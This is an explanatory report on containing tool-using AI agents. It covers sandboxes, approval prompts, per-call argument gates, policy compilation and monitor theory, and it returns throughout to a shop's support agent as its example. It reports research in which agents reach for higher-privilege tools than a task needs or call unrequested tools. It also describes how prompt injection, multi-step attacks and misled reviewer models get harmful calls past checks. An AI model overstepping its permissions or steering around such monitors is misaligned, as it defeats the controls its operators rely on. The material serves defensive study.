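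Sandboxes can also leave credentials exposed. Developers keep passwords and access keys in files and environment variables, and a sandboxed command in Claude Code can read almost the whole computer by default, though the user can name files and variables to hide. Codex's cloud version makes configured secrets available while it installs software, then removes them before the agent starts. Running an agent in a container, a separate environment on the same computer, protects the rest of the machine but not what is inside the container. OpenAI warns that if the user has turned off the sandbox inside the container, a hostile project can steal anything there, including the credentials for Codex.

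Claude Code can also mask a credential. The command receives a meaningless placeholder, and the proxy substitutes the real key when a request goes to a host the user has approved for it. The proxy must decrypt the traffic to do this. A program that steals the placeholder and sends it elsewhere doesn't expose the real key. But masking does little to prevent misuse, because the agent can still use the key at the approved host for anything the key allows there.

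Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands but not the agent's own tools for reading files and fetching pages, or most of the outside tools that a user connects. Permission rules apply to those. A rule against reading a file stops the built-in reading tool and many shell commands that name the file, but it doesn't stop a script from opening the file. The University of Vermont gives its staff a table showing which control covers what, since a user who sets up only one may wrongly believe that a file is safe.

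An agent can also do harm within its limits. It may delete the project's files or put a mistake into the shop's payment code. A sandbox can't distinguish this from useful editing, because the agent's job is to change those files. OpenAI recommends version control, so that a developer can review and undo the agent's changes. The review also matters for security, because the developer will eventually run the code outside the sandbox.

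Commands may also run outside the sandbox. If a required component is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands without a sandbox, though an administrator can make it stop instead. Some common programs, such as Docker, which runs containers, don't work inside a sandbox. A user who exempts Docker with a broad rule lets the agent do everything Docker can do.

### Approval prompts

Slides from a UT Austin course distinguish between what an agent can access and when it must ask for permission, which users of these products tend to confuse. Before sandboxes, the products relied on permission prompts for both. Users had to judge whether each unfamiliar command might do harm, which requires the same knowledge of the shell that the checkers lacked.

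People also get tired of approving commands. The slides call this prompt fatigue, and Zed describes approving every action as tedious. A user who has approved fifty harmless commands may not read the next one carefully, and an attacker needs only one approval.

A sandbox lets vendors drop most of these prompts. Claude Code has a mode that runs sandboxed commands without a prompt, except for some that the user or Anthropic has singled out. Codex edits files and runs commands in the project folder without asking, but asks before it uses the network or changes anything outside that folder. The remaining prompts are about actions that go outside the sandbox. They should be rarer, and the user can judge a request to contact a new host more easily than a line of shell code.

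Vendors have begun to hand these remaining decisions to a model. Since May 2026, Cursor's recommended default has been a mode called Auto-review, which runs commands on the allow-list immediately, runs other shell commands in the sandbox if possible, and has a small language model judge the rest. The model can read files first, for example to find out what a script does. Codex can send its approval requests to a similar reviewer, which looks for signs of data theft, searches for credentials, lasting damage to security settings and destructive actions. If the reviewer fails or takes too long, the action doesn't run.

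Such a reviewer doesn't become less careful after many requests. But Cursor says its classifier can allow a call that the user would have blocked, and an earlier version of its documentation put this warning under the heading "Auto-review is not a security boundary". Malicious text that misled the agent might also mislead the reviewer, particularly if both read the same files. Even a reviewer that rarely made mistakes could still allow a harmful call, so it would not contain the agent.

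Command allow-lists once decided which commands could run without asking the user. In several products, they now also decide which commands can run outside the sandbox. In Codex, a rule that allows a command lets it run outside the sandbox without a prompt. OpenAI's own engineers use such rules for common harmless commands, according to the company's *Running Codex safely*. Cursor's documentation stated in May 2026 that Cursor runs listed commands without sandbox restrictions. In Claude Code, a rule that allows a command also approves a retry outside the sandbox if the command fails inside it.

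A mistake in such a list can therefore do more damage than skipping an approval prompt. If the checker misjudges a command, or if an earlier step has changed what a permitted command does, the command may run with the developer's full rights. Claude Code users can prevent this by forbidding attempts to run commands outside the sandbox. VS Code separates approval from sandboxing, and according to Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code*, approving a command doesn't expand what the sandbox lets it reach.

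## Is a list of permitted tools enough when the arguments are free?

A permitted tool can still do serious harm if the model chooses its arguments freely, so a program outside the model also has to check the values in every call against a policy. Such checks have done well in tests so far, but it is harder to write a policy that stops attacks without blocking legitimate requests.

### Three checks on a refund

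Until now the support agent's refund tool has taken an order number and an amount. Suppose the shop adds a third argument, the account to pay, because some customers have closed the account they paid from. A stranger's email then misleads the agent, and the model outputs this call:

```
refund(order="K-1047", amount=20.00, account="<a stranger's account>")
```

The call passes the allow-list because the refund tool is on it, and it passes the type checks because the order and the account are text and the amount is a number. Only per-call authorization would stop the payment, because it checks whether the agent may refund this amount, for this order, to this account.

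### Default settings in three frameworks

Developers often build agents with a framework, a library that runs the loop of model outputs and tool calls. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) reports a June 2026 audit of the public source code of LangChain, its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe. The audit looked for code that checks the argument values of a call after the model outputs it and before the tool runs, and refuses the call if those values are not permitted.

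LangChain and LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and Stripe's toolkit all limit which tools an agent can call, but by default none of them checks whether the agent is allowed to use the argument values it supplies. LangChain and LangGraph look up the tool by name, usually check the argument types, and run it. LlamaIndex checks that the named tool exists and passes on whatever arguments the model supplied. Stripe's toolkit has a list of permitted actions, and its access keys can be restricted to certain operations, but within those limits it forwards whatever amount, currency and customer the model supplied. An agent built this way can become a confused deputy, a program tricked into misusing its authority on someone else's behalf.

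Mellafe Zuvic demonstrated the gap with a fixed model output that gave an instruction to change a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain's normal code made the change on a simulated payment system, and a companion test with LlamaIndex gave the same result.

The frameworks leave this check to the developer, so the audit doesn't class the gap as a vulnerability in any of them. The audit also didn't cover Stripe's own servers, which may do further checks. LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop* page describes an add-on that developers can use to compare each call with a configurable policy and pause the agent until a person decides. By default, it groups all the calls from one model turn into a single review request, but LangChain recommends separate reviews for new agents.

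Some platforms offer rules about values. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, documents a refund rule with this condition:

```
context.input.amount < 1000
```

The rule caps each refund. But according to AWS, such a rule can use only the tool's input as context. The cap can't depend on what the customer paid for the order or whether the shop has already refunded it.

### ScopeGate

Mellafe Zuvic also wrote a gate called ScopeGate, which runs between the model and the tools. It contains no language model, and it puts every call through five stages:

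1. **Scope.** The policy must cover the tool. ScopeGate refuses a call to any other tool, including one with a slightly misspelled name.
2. **Permitted values.** If the policy restricts an argument, such as the account, the value must be on the policy's list.
3. **Money ceiling.** The amount must be an ordinary finite number from zero up to the limit.
4. **Idempotency.** Some tools require an idempotency key, a label that lets a payment system recognise a repeated request and carry it out only once. The key has to come from the shop's software and not from the model.
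5. **Default deny.** ScopeGate allows a call only if it has passed every other stage, and treats any error along the way as a refusal.

The stranger's refund would pass the scope check but fail the check on permitted values. The people who run the system write the policy and store it where the model can't change it.

An early version of ScopeGate had a flaw in its money check. Computer arithmetic includes a special value called "not a number", or NaN, for results such as zero divided by zero. NaN is neither greater nor less than any number, so a test for amounts above the ceiling didn't catch it. The repair turned the condition around:

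```
Prototype:  refuse if amount > ceiling
Repaired:   allow only if amount is finite and 0 <= amount <= ceiling
```

The prototype's condition was in effect a deny-list for large amounts, with the usual weakness of such lists.

Mellafe Zuvic found this flaw with a set of 48 prepared bad calls, including altered spellings of permitted values, arguments of the wrong type, odd amounts and missing keys. After the repair, none of the 48 passed. A language model, GLM-5.2, then made 40 attempts to get a bad call through, and received ScopeGate's reason after each refusal. ScopeGate refused all 29 unauthorized calls. Nine other attempts were malformed, and the remaining two were harmless calls, which it allowed. It also allowed all ten legitimate calls in a separate test.

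These numbers are small. Even if the 48 calls were a random sample of everything an attacker might try, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 6 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The limit is about 10 percent for the 29 attempts, and the true rate of wrongful refusals could be as high as 26 percent for the ten legitimate calls. The samples weren't random, because the person who wrote the gate also chose the cases. GLM-5.2 also had only 40 tries.

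The gate's simplicity is better evidence than the tests, because its decision procedure fits on half a page and a reviewer can confirm by reading it that every allowed call meets the policy's conditions. The reviewer would still have to establish that every call goes through the gate, that the payment system interprets the values the same way the gate does, and that the policy is right.

### Attacks that need no extra tool

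Even if an agent has only the tools that each task needs, an attack can use those tools with different values, such as another recipient. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) provides a way to estimate how many attacks this restriction would miss, by comparing the tools that the user's task and the attack require in each of the AgentDojo benchmark's 629 security cases. In 524 cases, the attack needs at least one additional tool. In 85, it needs only tools the task already uses, with a different value. The other 20 fit neither group, mostly because the attack involves no tool call.

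A perfect list for each task would therefore still leave 85 of the 609 classified attacks (14 percent) possible. The share is 29 percent in the banking tasks, because many users there want to make a payment and so does the attacker.

Li and colleagues' defence, ToolFence, tries to stop these attacks by restricting where values come from. As in Shavit's auditing program, a model first turns the user's request into a plan, and ordinary code compares every call with it. ToolFence's plan is a set of permissions, each naming a tool and a source for every sensitive argument. For example, a payment might have to use an amount stated in the request and a recipient from the bill the user named. The code also counts how often the agent has used each permission, so an attacker can't make the agent repeat a single payment. If the agent needs a step the permissions don't cover, another model reviews the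 request and may add a permission.

On AgentDojo, with the model Qwen3-max, ToolFence reduced the attack success rate from 21.2 percent to zero. Without an attack, the agent completed 64.3 percent of tasks, compared with 66.3 percent before. Li and colleagues then removed parts of the system to find out what each contributed, using a different benchmark and the model Llama 3.3 70B:

| Configuration | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack |
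|---|---|---|
| No defence | 45.4% | 40.1% |
| ToolFence without checks on argument values | 24.0% | 45.0% |
| ToolFence without added permissions | 4.8% | 35.8% |
| Full ToolFence | 5.1% | 44.3% |

Checking values prevented most attacks that got past the other checks, and it lowered task completion by less than one point. Being able to add permissions mattered more for usefulness. Without it, ToolFence blocked so many necessary steps that the agent completed fewer tasks than it did with no defence.

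A check on where a value came from fails if the attacker gets the value into a trusted place. In another test, ToolFence allowed five of 285 unauthorized calls, all in one banking task where the user's own request gave the attacker's account number as a new landlord's. ToolFence did less well against attacks spread over many emails and files, which succeeded 20 to 38 percent of the time, depending on the model. Some made a harmful step look necessary to the task, and the reviewing model approved it.

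### Tools with more power than the task needs

Agents also use powerful tools unnecessarily when nobody is attacking them. In June 2026, *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues) tested this with 544 simulated scenarios. Each gave an agent a task, three tools with narrow rights and three with broader ones, such as administrator access or the ability to skip an approval step. Two language models and human reviewers had confirmed that any of the six tools could do the job. The simulation made calls to the narrow tools fail with temporary faults such as connection errors. An agent failed the test if, within five turns, it used a broader tool while it still had a narrow one to try.

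Six of the eleven models failed in more than 30 percent of the scenarios. The small open model Qwen3-8B failed most often, at 64.9 percent, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10 percent. The temporary faults had a large effect. GPT-5.2 chose a broader tool immediately in five scenarios, after trying one narrow tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. Counting the later switches as failures is strict, since an engineer might also give up on the narrow tools after two connection errors.

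Ordinary safety training didn't reliably keep agents from using broader tools than they needed. Yang and colleagues tested a method that worked well at teaching two small models to refuse harmful requests. But unnecessary use of broader tools fell only from 68.8 to 62.5 percent in one model, and rose from 50.4 to 60.7 percent in the other. Instructions in the prompt to prefer narrow tools helped, but less after a tool had failed. Training aimed specifically at unnecessary use of broader tools worked better, and cut Qwen3-8B's rate to 27 percent.

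Agents may also call more tools than a request requires. *OverAct* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on requests in areas such as banking and healthcare, with six tools for each area. A user who asks for a bank balance needs one call, but an agent might also fetch the transaction history and card details. On average, each model called between 1.18 and 2.39 times as many tools as necessary. The models called almost no extra tools when the request was precise, but 2.7 times as many as necessary when it was vague. The paper counts a tool as necessary only if the user's literal words required it, so the extra calls include some that users would have welcomed.

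Both results support keeping the list of tools short as well as checking their argument values. If a support agent can issue refunds through either a limited refund tool or a general payment tool, it may switch to the payment tool when the refund tool temporarily fails. A policy that restricts the refund tool then won't limit refunds unless it also restricts general payments.

### Who writes the policy

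A developer can write the policy by hand, or a model can derive one from each user request or translate a company's written rules into code. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) surveyed 14 policy mechanisms in products and found that 11 were fixed before deployment and that none generated or rewrote its rules while the agent worked. A fixed policy is predictable, but somebody has to update it whenever the agent gets a new tool.

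The simplest way to automate this would be to let the agent state, before each call, which argument values are allowed. Mellafe Zuvic points out that this is circular. If the stranger's email can get the model to refund the wrong account, it can also get the model to put that account on the permitted list. The gate would then approve the attacker's value because it matched a policy the attacker had influenced.

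ToolFence avoids the circularity by using a separate model that reads only the user's request and trusted descriptions of the tools. *Sapien* (2026) also derives its policies from the trusted request, and concludes that current models can do this well "without humans writing or auditing policies". Mellafe Zuvic disagrees, and would exclude model output from the policy at every stage, even when a model drafts it in advance. This rule is stricter than the circularity argument requires, since a stranger's email can't influence a model that never reads it. But it also protects against tampered models and ordinary drafting mistakes.

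*Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) reports that when a model translated access rules directly into code, it left out the ownership condition in 60 percent of the policies that needed it, and the condition on a record's status in 44 percent of the policies that needed it. In one typical error, the code was valid and ran normally, but it turned a rule for "the assigned nurse" into a rule for every nurse.

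AWS's service can also translate an administrator's plain-language rules into formal ones. According to the AWS security blog, it then checks that the result refers to real tools and arguments, and uses mathematical analysis to find faulty rules. These checks catch many errors, but a rule that admits every nurse is consistent, and only somebody who knows what the hospital intended would recognise it as wrong.

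Deriving a policy from the request is also a problem when the request leaves out the important values. The shop's only trusted instruction to its agent is to answer the support mail. It doesn't name an order, an amount or an account, so these all come from strangers' emails. Follow-up requests are also difficult because, as Christodorescu and colleagues note, the permissions have to change while the agent's context already contains untrusted text. Clearing the context would be safe, but the agent would lose what it had learned.

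A second policy can limit the damage from a bad one. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which the owner of the data writes a policy that sets the maximum an agent may do, and another policy, specific to the agent, can only reduce it. If *O* is the set of calls that the owner permits and *A* the set that the agent's policy permits, the agent can make only the calls in *O* ∩ *A*. A mistake that makes *A* too large therefore cannot let the agent make calls outside *O*.

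Millstone and colleagues tested a system of this kind, which also removes protected data from the tools' results, on simulated versions of two business applications. A trial failed if protected data reached the agent or its answer, or if a forbidden action went through. The failure rate fell from 57.6 percent with only instructions in the prompt to 0.2 percent with the system. The agents also fulfilled fewer requests, 60.9 percent compared with 79.1 percent, partly because some could be fulfilled only by breaking the rules. The share of trials that were both useful and safe rose by about 22 percentage points.

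### Compiling written rules

Many companies already have written procedures for their human staff. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) translates such a document into a gate. A model reads the document five times and proposes rules, and a majority vote decides which to keep. Ordinary code checks the proposed rules and repairs or rejects faulty ones. At run time the gate uses no model and takes its facts only from tool results and the user's own messages, so an agent's claim that the customer has approved a payment has no effect.

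The checks are necessary because many of the proposed rules could not have worked. One policy told agents to authenticate the customer before doing anything else. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication, including the two that perform authentication, so no conversation could have started. Of the proposed rules, 37 percent of the 79 for an airline and 13 percent of the 53 for a retailer had a structural fault.

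Other rules run but enforce the wrong condition. A telephone company's policy required agents to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but the model wrote a rule that blocked payment requests when the bill was overdue. Yu and colleagues found the error by replaying the rule on records of earlier conversations. It would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in those that had ended successfully.

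The researchers tested the finished gates on τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, with a small open model as the agent. They used separate handwritten rules to measure how often the agent's changes to bookings or orders broke the company's policy. With the gates, the rate fell from 66.3 to 2.6 percent for the airline and from 30.8 to 6.9 percent for the retailer. Task success rose for the airline, where breaking the rules usually meant failing the task, and didn't change significantly for the retailer. About half of the retailer's remaining violations concerned two clauses that the compiler had missed, and the gate gives no warning when a rule is missing.

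For AgentDojo, Yu and colleagues had to write the policies themselves. The banking policy permits payments only to recipients that the user has named or has dealt with before. It reduced the attack success rate from 46.5 percent to zero, although in 8 of 288 cases the agent sent money that the attacker had asked for to somebody the user had dealt with before. The policy also blocked legitimate work. In one task the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, and both the real account number and the attacker's appear only in that file. The gate refused to pay either one. (Progent, which derives its policy from the user's request, let some of the attacker's payments through in the same task, because the request didn't name an account.)

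With no attack present, the share of tasks completed fell much further in the Slack workspace, from 90.5 to 14.3 percent. Users there ask for things like a summary of an article that a colleague has posted, so the agent has to find the link by reading messages, just as it would find an attacker's link.

### A policy for the support agent

The shop could write the following policy for its four tools. It assumes that the mail server has verified the sender's address.

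| Tool | Condition |
|---|---|
| Read mail | Support mailbox only |
| Look up a customer | The customer's registered address is the sender's address |
| Issue a refund | The order belongs to that customer, the account is the one that paid, and 0 < amount ≤ min(50, price − earlier refunds) |
| Send mail | The recipient is the sender |

The gate takes the price, the earlier refunds and the paying account from the shop's own database, never from the email. For a kettle that cost 20 euros, the policy gives these results:

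| Proposed refund | Result |
|---|---|
| 20 euros to the account that paid | Allowed |
| The same refund again | Refused, because nothing is left to refund |
| 20,000 euros to the account that paid | Refused, because of the amount |
| 20 euros to a stranger's account | Refused, because of the account |
| 20 euros to the customer's new account | Refused, because of the account |

The last refusal is a mistake. The customer has closed her old account and given the new number in her email, and the shop added the account argument to the tool for this situation. But somebody who had broken into her mailbox could send the same email with a different number. The gate has no information to distinguish the two cases, and a better model wouldn't have it either.

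The shop could get that information elsewhere by asking the customer to log in to its website and enter the new account there. The policy could then permit any account entered that way. The shop could also pass such requests to an employee, who would phone the customer. If it does neither, it should remove the account argument and have the refund tool's own code look up the account that paid, since the policy never permits any other value.

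## Can permitted actions add up to a forbidden result?

An agent can leak data or destroy a file through a series of calls that each pass a check individually. To prevent this, a checker has to take earlier calls into account. Rules that do this can be reliable, but they usually also block some harmless work.

### A lookup and an email

The policy for the shop's support agent lets it write only to the customer who emailed. Suppose a parcel goes missing and the agent has to ask the courier about it. The shop adds the courier to the permitted recipients, and the agent makes two calls:

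```
look_up(customer="<the sender>")
send_mail(to="<the courier>", body="...")
```

Both calls meet the policy. The customer has written to the shop, so the agent may open her record, and the courier is now a permitted recipient. Whether the outcome is acceptable depends on what the agent writes. The courier needs the order number and the delivery address, but it should not learn what else the customer has bought or that she has an unpaid bill. The lookup puts her whole record, including these details, in the model's context. The model might include too much in its message by mistake. Somebody at the courier might also ask for more in a reply, which the agent will read.

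If the agent had sent the email before opening the record, the email couldn't have contained anything from the record. So a checker can't judge the email without knowing whether the agent had already opened the record. It could search the email for the customer's phone number, but that would catch only an exact copy, and the model may summarise or translate what it has read.

This is a composition failure, a forbidden result reached through permitted steps. Script gadgets are a similar failure on web pages, where permitted markup and an approved script together run an attacker's code. Some composition failures involve amounts rather than data. A limit of 50 euros per refund would allow a hundred refunds of 50 euros, so the shop's policy subtracts earlier refunds from the price of the order.

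### Private data, strangers' text and a way out

A simple rule about dangerous combinations comes from Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*. Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", advises users never to give an agent all of the following at once:

- access to private data
- exposure to text that an attacker could have written
- a way to communicate with the outside that could carry the data away

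The attacker's text contains the instruction, the private data is what he wants, and the outside connection delivers it to him. If any of the three is missing, this kind of theft fails.

A list of tool names doesn't always show which of these an agent has. Willison describes a tool server for the code-hosting site GitHub that had all three by itself, because it could read public comments, open private projects and publish changes. Almost any web request can carry data out, even one that loads an image. In CVE-2026-54316, recorded in MITRE's *Claude Code* (2026), data could get out through a website that Anthropic had approved in advance.

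According to Willison, vendors fixed most of the reported data-theft vulnerabilities by blocking the route through which data could leave. They can't do this for users who combine tools from several sources, because no single vendor controls the combination.

Willison's rule covers only stolen data. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends it to other harm. Until somebody finds a reliable way to detect prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

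- **A:** it processes untrustworthy input.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it changes state or communicates externally.

An agent that needs all three should not work without supervision, which usually means that a person approves its actions. Meta illustrates the choice with an agent that manages somebody's email:

| Property removed | What the email agent may do |
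|---|---|
| A | Read mail only from trusted senders |
| B | Work in a test environment without sensitive data |
| C | Send mail only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft |

An agent can also change configuration during a session. For example, it might search the web first, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

In *Prompt injection*, Willison (2025) was at first enthusiastic about the rule because it covered changes of state. Willison also thought it the best practical advice available, since attacks in a paper from the same month had got past 12 published defences against injection and jailbreaks, most of them in more than 90 percent of attempts. But Willison objected that Meta's diagram marked the combination of A and C as "safe". An agent that reads hostile text (A) and can change things (C) may do damage without seeing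 any private data.

Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B includes every sensitive system, so an agent without B can change only things that don't matter, such as files in a tight sandbox. Meta changed the label to "lower risk". His reply answers the objection but makes the rule harder to apply, because a developer has to decide which systems are sensitive before counting the properties.

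In a commentary with the same title as Meta's post, *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a security blogger asks whether "change state" includes the agent's own internal state. This matters if the agent has a memory, because in one session, with A and B, it might read a hostile email and save a note about it. In the next, with B and C, it might read the note and act on it. Each session would satisfy the rule, but the attacker's text would have reached an agent that can send mail.

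The support agent has all three properties, since it reads strangers' mail, opens customer records and issues refunds. Meta's rule would therefore require a person to approve its actions. This is stricter than necessary for some of them, because the rule depends on what an agent can do and not on whose data goes where. If the agent can open only the sender's record and write only to the sender, the data goes back to the person it belongs to.

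### Harmful tasks in harmless steps

*STAC* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents notice when a series of harmless-looking steps leads to a harmful result. Its 483 cases used simulated banks, offices, travel agencies and other settings. Each case involved two to six tool calls, and only the last call revealed the purpose, such as destroying the only remaining copy of a document. The tested model received a conversation in which the earlier calls had already happened, and the attacker then had up to three messages to get it to make the last call.

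| Model | Success after one message | Success after three messages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 87.4% | 93.4% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 85.7% | 95.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 85.3% | 93.2% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 86.3% | 92.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 85.9% | 94.0% |
| Mistral-Large | 82.8% | 92.3% |
| Mistral-Small | 80.7% | 91.3% |
| Magistral-Small | 46.2% | 77.8% |

The average after three messages was 91.2 percent. Magistral-Small seldom refused, and its figure was lower mostly because it sometimes couldn't complete the task.

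Splitting the task into steps accounts for only part of this success. In 390 of the cases, the researchers also asked for the final result in a single message, without the earlier steps. That worked 72.8 percent of the time, compared with 95.1 percent for the full attack, so the models would have done much of the harm anyway. The last call could also be harmful by itself, so a strict check on its arguments might have stopped some of the attacks.

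The attacker in these tests was the agent's user, such as someone with a stolen account, and knew all the tools and data in advance. Li, He and colleagues didn't test text injected through an email. The success rate fell to 35.5 percent when the attacker targeted GPT-4.1 on real tool servers and knew only the tools' descriptions. On the same tasks, an attacker without a prepared chain succeeded 12.5 percent of the time. All eight models tested date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

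The researchers also tried several defences, all of which added or marked text in the model's prompt. Their reasoning-based defence told the agent to weigh the harms and benefits of a tool call, considering the whole conversation, before making it. With GPT-4.1, this reduced the attack success rate after one message from 87.4 to 58.6 percent. By the third message the rate had risen to 86.7 percent, about seven points below the rate with no defence at that point. ToolShield, which adds advice drawn from earlier attacks in the same settings, kept the rate lower, at 78.1 percent after three messages. On three other models, between 74.3 and 92.5 percent of attacks succeeded despite the prompt defences.

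Attackers who knew the exact text of a defence did 7 to 10 points worse. They tended to abandon the natural-looking conversation that had worked before and argue with the defence directly, which gave the model a reason to refuse.

These defences all left the decision to the model, so none of them could contain the agent. Li, He and colleagues didn't test a separate program that watches the sequence of calls and blocks some of them. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested separate programs, but their rules judged one call at a time, and the paper cites the STAC results as a limit of that approach. In experiments with six newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rules reduced leaks of personal information in every model. But the models attempted forbidden calls just as often whether or not the rules blocked them. A developer therefore shouldn't expect an agent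 to become more careful just because a monitor blocks its calls.

### A table of pairs

A developer might try to approve every combination of tools in advance. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents*, describe an agent's run as a sequence of calls, each chosen in light of the earlier calls and their results. With 20 tools, the number of possible sequences of five calls is

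20⁵ = 3,200,000

A person who reviewed one sequence every second, day and night, would need 37 days, and that counts only tool names, not argument values. A table of ordered pairs needs just 20 × 20 = 400 entries, which one person could fill in within a day or two.

Acharya and Gupta (2026), in *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents*, propose such a table as part of a larger design. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard for connecting agents to outside tools.) For each ordered pair, the policy determines whether the second tool may run after the first in the same run:

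ρ(first tool, second tool) = allow, deny or audit

For three of the support agent's tools, the shop might choose these entries:

| First tool | Then read mail | Then look up a customer | Then send mail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read mail | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Look up a customer | Allow | Allow | Deny |
| Send mail | Allow | Allow | Allow |

How well this works depends on what "after" means. If it means "directly after", the agent can look up a customer, read another email and then send one, because the table allows reading after a lookup and sending after reading. The customer's record stays in the model's context, so the sent email could contain data from it.

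The shop could apply the table to any later call, however many steps come between, and the denied entry would then block this run. But some harms require three abilities together, as in Willison's rule, and a developer might have good reasons to allow every pair of them. An agent that reads strangers' mail and looks up records, but can't send anything, won't leak the records. One that reads strangers' mail and sends replies, but can't look up records, has none to leak. One that looks up records and sends mail, but doesn't read strangers' mail, hasn't received a stranger's instructions. A table that allows all these pairs also allows an agent to do all three in one run.

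Amounts cause the same problem. Suppose the shop wants a person to approve anything beyond 100 euros in refunds to one customer in a week. The agent may then issue two refunds of 50 euros on its own, but needs approval for a third. The table has a single entry for a refund after a refund. If that entry is "allow", the agent can issue any number of refunds, and if it is "deny", the agent can't issue the second. A table of three-action sequences would have 8,000 entries and could still miss harm that takes four steps.

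Acharya and Gupta call their composition policies a first step. They write that a complete solution would need proofs that tools which are safe separately remain safe together, and they leave this as an open problem. They haven't implemented the design.

### What a monitor can enforce

A monitor that records the whole run so far can enforce more than a table of pairs can. For instance, it can add up the refunds and refuse the third. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) works out the limits of such a monitor, which observes one run step by step and stops it before a step that would break the policy. The monitor has no information about what the monitored program would do later, or would have done with different input.

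Schneider found that a policy must meet three conditions before a monitor of this kind can enforce it:

1. Each run is acceptable or unacceptable by itself, whatever other runs the program might produce.
2. Once a run has broken the policy, nothing that follows can make it acceptable again.
3. Every violation becomes apparent after a finite number of steps.

The second condition excludes some sensible policies. Suppose the shop requires a confirmation email after every refund. A run breaks this policy immediately after a refund and satisfies it again when the agent sends the email. A monitor can't wait for the email, since the agent might stop before sending it. The shop would do better to have the refund tool send the confirmation itself.

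Policies that meet all three conditions are called safety properties. Informally, a safety property states that some bad thing never happens. If Γ is the set of acceptable runs, σ is a run, and σ[..*i*]τ means the first *i* steps of σ followed by any continuation τ, then Γ is a safety property when

σ ∉ Γ ⇒ there is an *i* such that, for every τ, σ[..*i*]τ ∉ Γ

If a policy is a safety property, every run that violates it contains a point after which nothing can make the run acceptable. An allow-list of tool calls fits this definition, because a run violates it as soon as the agent makes a call that isn't on the list. The limit on weekly refunds fits it too. "Every customer eventually gets an answer" doesn't, because an answer could still come later. Adding a 24-hour deadline makes it a safety property, but stopping the agent won't make it answer in time. Schneider notes that a policy must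 be a safety property to be enforceable, but that this isn't always sufficient.

*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, later refined the result for actions that a monitor can observe but not prevent, such as the web searches that Anthropic runs on its own servers. If the shop wants no search to follow a lookup, the monitor has to refuse the lookup whenever web search is switched on.

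### Leaks that no single run reveals

The shop would like the courier to learn nothing about unpaid bills. It might express this through noninterference, which Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, introduced. One group of users doesn't interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group sees. Let *w* be any sequence of commands by all the users, and let *w* − *G* be the same sequence without the commands of group *G*. Then *G* doesn't interfere with user *u* if, for every *w*,

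output to *u* after *w* = output to *u* after (*w* − *G*)

Here *G* could be the bookkeepers who mark bills as unpaid, and *u* could be the courier. The agent is part of the system between them. The condition holds if the courier would receive the same emails if the bookkeepers had done nothing. The shop can still let changes of address affect the courier's emails, because it decides which users and commands the condition covers.

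Noninterference compares runs, so it fails Schneider's first condition. A small example shows why this defeats a monitor. Suppose the agent asks the courier to call back on either Monday or Tuesday. Four runs are possible:

| Run | Does the customer have an unpaid bill? | Day in the email |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Monday |
| 2 | No | Monday |
| 3 | Yes | Tuesday |
| 4 | No | Tuesday |

An agent that always writes "Monday" produces runs 1 and 2, and one that always writes "Tuesday" produces runs 3 and 4. Both are harmless because the courier learns nothing about the bill. A third agent writes "Monday" for customers with an unpaid bill and "Tuesday" for everyone else. It produces runs 1 and 4, so the courier learns who owes money.

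A monitor would have to reject run 1 or run 4 to stop the third agent. But the first agent also produces run 1 and the second also produces run 4, and neither of them leaks, so neither run on its own shows that an agent is leaking. Both emails are also ordinary, so a list of permitted messages wouldn't help. *Mathematical Models of Computer Security* makes the general point that security properties "cannot be captured by simply outlawing certain behaviours".

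Blocking more runs can even create a leak. An agent that picks the day at random can produce all four runs, so the courier learns nothing about the bill from the day. If a monitor blocked runs 2 and 3, only runs 1 and 4 would remain, and the day would reveal the bill. This can't happen with safety properties, which still hold when a monitor blocks more runs.

The shop could test for such leaks by giving two copies of the agent the same email, changing only the bill in one copy's record, and comparing what they write to the courier. If the model varies its answers at random, the shop has to use the same random choices in both copies or compare how often each answer occurs. This would probably catch the third agent, but testing covers only the inputs somebody thought to try.

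### No sending after reading a secret

A monitor can still prevent the leak by enforcing a stricter rule. One of Schneider's examples forbids a program to send any message after it has read a file. The monitor needs only two states:

```
Nothing read:   allow every call; after reading a secret, go to "Secret read"
Secret read:    allow every call except sending
```

There is no way back to the first state. If every customer record counts as a secret, a run of the support agent might go like this:

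| Call | State before the call | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Read the customer's email | Nothing read | Allowed |
| Tell her that the shop has received it | Nothing read | Allowed |
| Look up her record | Nothing read | Allowed, and the state changes |
| Ask the courier where the parcel is | Secret read | Refused |
| Tell her that the shop is looking into it | Secret read | Refused |

The rule meets Schneider's conditions, because the bad thing is a message sent after a lookup, and the monitor can refuse it. The rule also keeps the record secret. Messages sent before the lookup can't depend on what the record contains, and the monitor refuses every later message whatever the record contains, so a refusal reveals nothing about the bill.

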